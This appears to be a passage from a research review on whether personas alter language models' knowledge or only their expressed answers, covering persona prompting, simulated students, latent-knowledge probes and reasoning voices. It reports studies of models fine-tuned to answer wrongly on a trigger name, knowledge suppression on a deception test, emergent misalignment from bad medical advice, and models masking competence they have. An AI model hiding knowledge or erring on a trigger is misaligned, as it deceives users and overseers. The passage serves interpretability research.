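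Details with no bearing on competence also affected accuracy. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered it by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the typical effect, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result among twelve names or six colours, but irrelevant details lowered accuracy on average too. A fair test of a low-knowledge persona would therefore compare it with both an irrelevant persona and no persona.

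They also tried having the model answer without a persona first and then revise its answer in character. In the largest models, this made irrelevant details less harmful, but accuracy also followed the character's expertise less closely. The model tended to keep its first answer when revising in character.

Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable gain from expert personas on difficult academic tests, while layperson, young child and toddler personas often lowered scores. This asymmetry fits the view that a persona governs what the model expresses, since playing a character can make the model withhold knowledge but can't give it knowledge it lacks. It also fits the opposing view if the default Assistant is already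 about as expert as the model can be.

Lennart Meincke, who worked on the same study, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. However, Search Engine Journal describes a study in which personas improved tone and safety most, but also reduced factual accuracy most, in the models best trained to follow instructions.

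### Simulated students who know too much

Teachers in training and developers of tutoring software need simulated students who make realistic mistakes, so too much competence is a problem. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls it "competence leakage" when a simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning that doesn't match its assigned profile. This leakage is in the model's behaviour, so a reader can see it in the answers without a probe.

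*HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that when a prompt asks a model to act as a student, the model performs at its own level, the differences between students largely disappear, and real errors rarely appear. In chess, *StudentSim* (2026) found that prompted models, including GPT-5.4, solved problems beyond the student's level but also missed problems that the student would have solved. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on reading in a second language, in which prompts could lower a model's scores but did not reliably reproduce learners' errors.

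A child who thinks that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7 is following a rule of adding the tops and adding the bottoms, and will also say that 1/2 + 1/5 = 2/7. A model that computes 7/12 and then replaces it with a wrong answer has no such rule, so its errors won't form a pattern. The student simulations look more like this, which favours the view that the model keeps its own competence and masks it in its output. But the model may instead have been trained on too few children's mistakes to imitate them well.

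Developers have responded by describing the student's knowledge more explicitly. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation is valid only if it specifies what the learner knows and how they learn. *HACHIMI-II* has the model predict the student's behaviour in the third person instead of playing the student, so the model no longer has to suppress its own knowledge.

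### The right answer beneath the wrong one

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to answer yes–no questions from a model's activations without relying on its output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested such methods in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, Alice accepts 34 + 25 = 59, while Bob accepts 69, the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models.

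Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict Alice's answers in her contexts, then applied them unchanged in Bob's. A probe that had learned to read what the model was about to say would follow Bob's errors, while one that had learned to read what was correct would not. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing), and calculated

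share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

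Probes from the middle layers worked best, and some from later layers predicted Bob's errors. But the final layer still contained the correct answers. A new probe trained on them in Bob's contexts reached 0.862 there, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. The late probes probably failed because they were trained in Alice's contexts, where the correct answer and the model's output always agree, so the training data could not separate the two.

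Bob's addition rule partly guarantees this result, because the model has to compute the true sum before it can change the first digit. Other rules don't require the correct answer. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and Bob only checked for words such as "not" and "never". On that task, the best method still recovered 86% of the gap in the harder test, so the model was computing an answer that Bob's rule didn't require.

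Bob is still an unusual character, because the training that produced him also taught the model to answer the same kinds of question correctly as Alice. The model may therefore have learned to compute both answers and use the name to choose between them. A model prompted to play a child has had no such training. How the model was trained also mattered somewhat. When Mallen and colleagues changed all the weights instead of adding a small adapter, the best method recovered 69% of the gap instead of 76%, averaged over all but one of the base models.

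Models can also drop a right answer when they are not playing a character. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) found that when a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, its later layers may overwrite a correct choice from the middle layers. *MechELK* (2026) likewise located factual knowledge mostly in layers 12 to 20 of 32, and found signs of suppression in later layers on a test of deceptive behaviour. Finding the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one therefore does not by itself show that a persona suppressed it.

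### Do models in character treat the character's errors as true?

Sturgeon and colleagues studied characters who sincerely held mistaken beliefs. They gave models 15 personas, including ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scored the statements with a truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false sentences and scaled so that the average false sentence scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

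With a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's name, era and other details in every identity test, but its representation of what was true hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained the character into the weights in two ways. One used 300 answers written in character. The other, Open Character Training, first used answers that fitted a written account of the character's worldview, then the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice, which produces the broad change of character known as emergent misalignment.

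They also tested behaviour. They presented a false claim as the model's own statement, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model's reply still supported the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
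| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model's figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because it was tested on harmful falsehoods, while the historical characters were tested on beliefs of their era. The shift of 0.28 is for claims about historical atrocities, which showed the largest shift. Still, the model trained on 300 answers spoke convincingly as the character and often took back the character's false beliefs when challenged, sometimes while staying in character.

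For a character who knows less, the most relevant statements are truths that the character's era rejected. Prompting and the lighter training did not significantly lower the probe's truth scores for these statements. Open Character Training did, and it also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The change in the model's answers is more certain than the change in its representations, because the latter appeared only with a probe retrained on the new model. Still, deep enough training in a character seems to affect what a model treats as true.

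In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger changes from context alone. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general yes–no questions. They included training examples that came after a user had declared "opposite day" so that the probe wouldn't simply learn which answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

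On general science questions, the probe still mostly separated true answers from false ones, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. On questions about chakras, the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0%, and the probe ranked false answers as more factual than true ones. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge, because the changes reverse so easily.

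It is unclear why Lampinen and colleagues found a reversal when Sturgeon and colleagues found almost no movement. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own "yes" or "no", whereas Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement by the user. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the statement in the model's turn. A long conversation may lead a model to adopt a role more fully than a description does. The opposite-day examples may also have failed to stop the probe from tracking whichever answer suited the conversation.

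A reversed probe also does not show that the facts are gone, since it still separates true answers from false ones with the labels swapped. But if the character gets every question wrong, a representation of only the character's opinions would produce the same reversal. Questions that the character sometimes answers correctly would help to distinguish a representation of the facts from a representation of the character's opinions. One could train a new probe on those questions within the conversation, as Mallen and colleagues did in Bob's contexts.

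### Reasoning in several voices

These probes mostly test facts and short calculations, which a model can handle without writing out steps. It does longer reasoning partly in the text it writes. If a problem takes ten written steps and a model playing a child writes two and then guesses, the right answer may not exist anywhere in its activations. The claim that a model keeps its knowledge while playing a character who knows less is therefore less plausible for long reasoning than for facts.

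Personas may be part of how a model reasons. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared what two models wrote while working on 8,262 problems. The models were DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. After the researchers adjusted for length, R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions that R1 then answered, and 21.3 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. A judge model also found that the voices in R1's reasoning were more varied in personality and expertise. On one chemistry problem, R1 repeatedly wrote objections to its own proposals, while V3 continued in a single voice and reached a wrong answer.

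Kim and colleagues also intervened on a smaller model derived from R1. Strengthening a feature for surprise in conversation improved the model's accuracy and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. When they trained base models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting, the models' reasoning began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective. Models first trained on dialogue-like reasoning improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

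If this account is right, erasing every persona feature could damage reasoning, because the model uses contrasting characters to find its mistakes. But a single careful person also writes "wait, that's wrong", and a judge model may count this as a second voice. Surprise could improve accuracy just by making the model check its work, with the varied personality features as a side effect. One could separate these explanations by suppressing the personality features but not the checking, and seeing whether accuracy falls.

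Herrmann and colleagues also measured how many independent directions the vectors for their eight reasoning styles span. They used effective rank, which equals 8 if all directions matter equally and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. It ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 across the four models. Solver and verifier were the closest pair, with an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with about 0.18 for interpreter and planner.

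So these reasoning styles can't all vary independently along the directions found for them. This is evidence about how the personas overlap with each other, not with knowledge. The vectors may also share a component for something general, such as working methodically. It is also uncertain what the vectors mean. Herrmann and colleagues used them to guess which persona a paragraph expressed, and in two of the four models this worked no better than favouring the most common labels.

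Character and competence can't be fully separated in these personas, partly because of how the personas are defined. A verifier is someone who checks results, so a model that plays one well will catch more mistakes, while a model that plays a careless reasoner well will catch fewer.

### Traits that are both character and competence

Hallucination involves both knowledge and disposition. A model can make something up either because it doesn't know the answer or because it is too willing to answer anyway. Bas and Novak treat hallucination as a disposition, and it was among the traits that steering strengthened most, by more than 60 points over prompting.

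Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the other 30. If steering makes it invent answers to those 30 but it still gets the 70 right, the only change is that it no longer admits ignorance. If it also gets 20 of the 70 wrong, it no longer expresses some of what it knew. A judge who scores only how much the model makes things up can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a multiple-choice exam without an "I don't know" option. To tell them apart, researchers would have to sort the questions beforehand by whether the unsteered model reliably answers them correctly.

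Carelessness is similar, except that it affects effort instead of honesty about ignorance. If capability means what a model can do when it tries, a careless persona may make the model try less without reducing its capability. One way to check is to ask the model to review its work while still in character. If it then finds its mistakes, it could have avoided them. If it can't find them until the persona is removed, the persona was limiting its reasoning as well as its effort.
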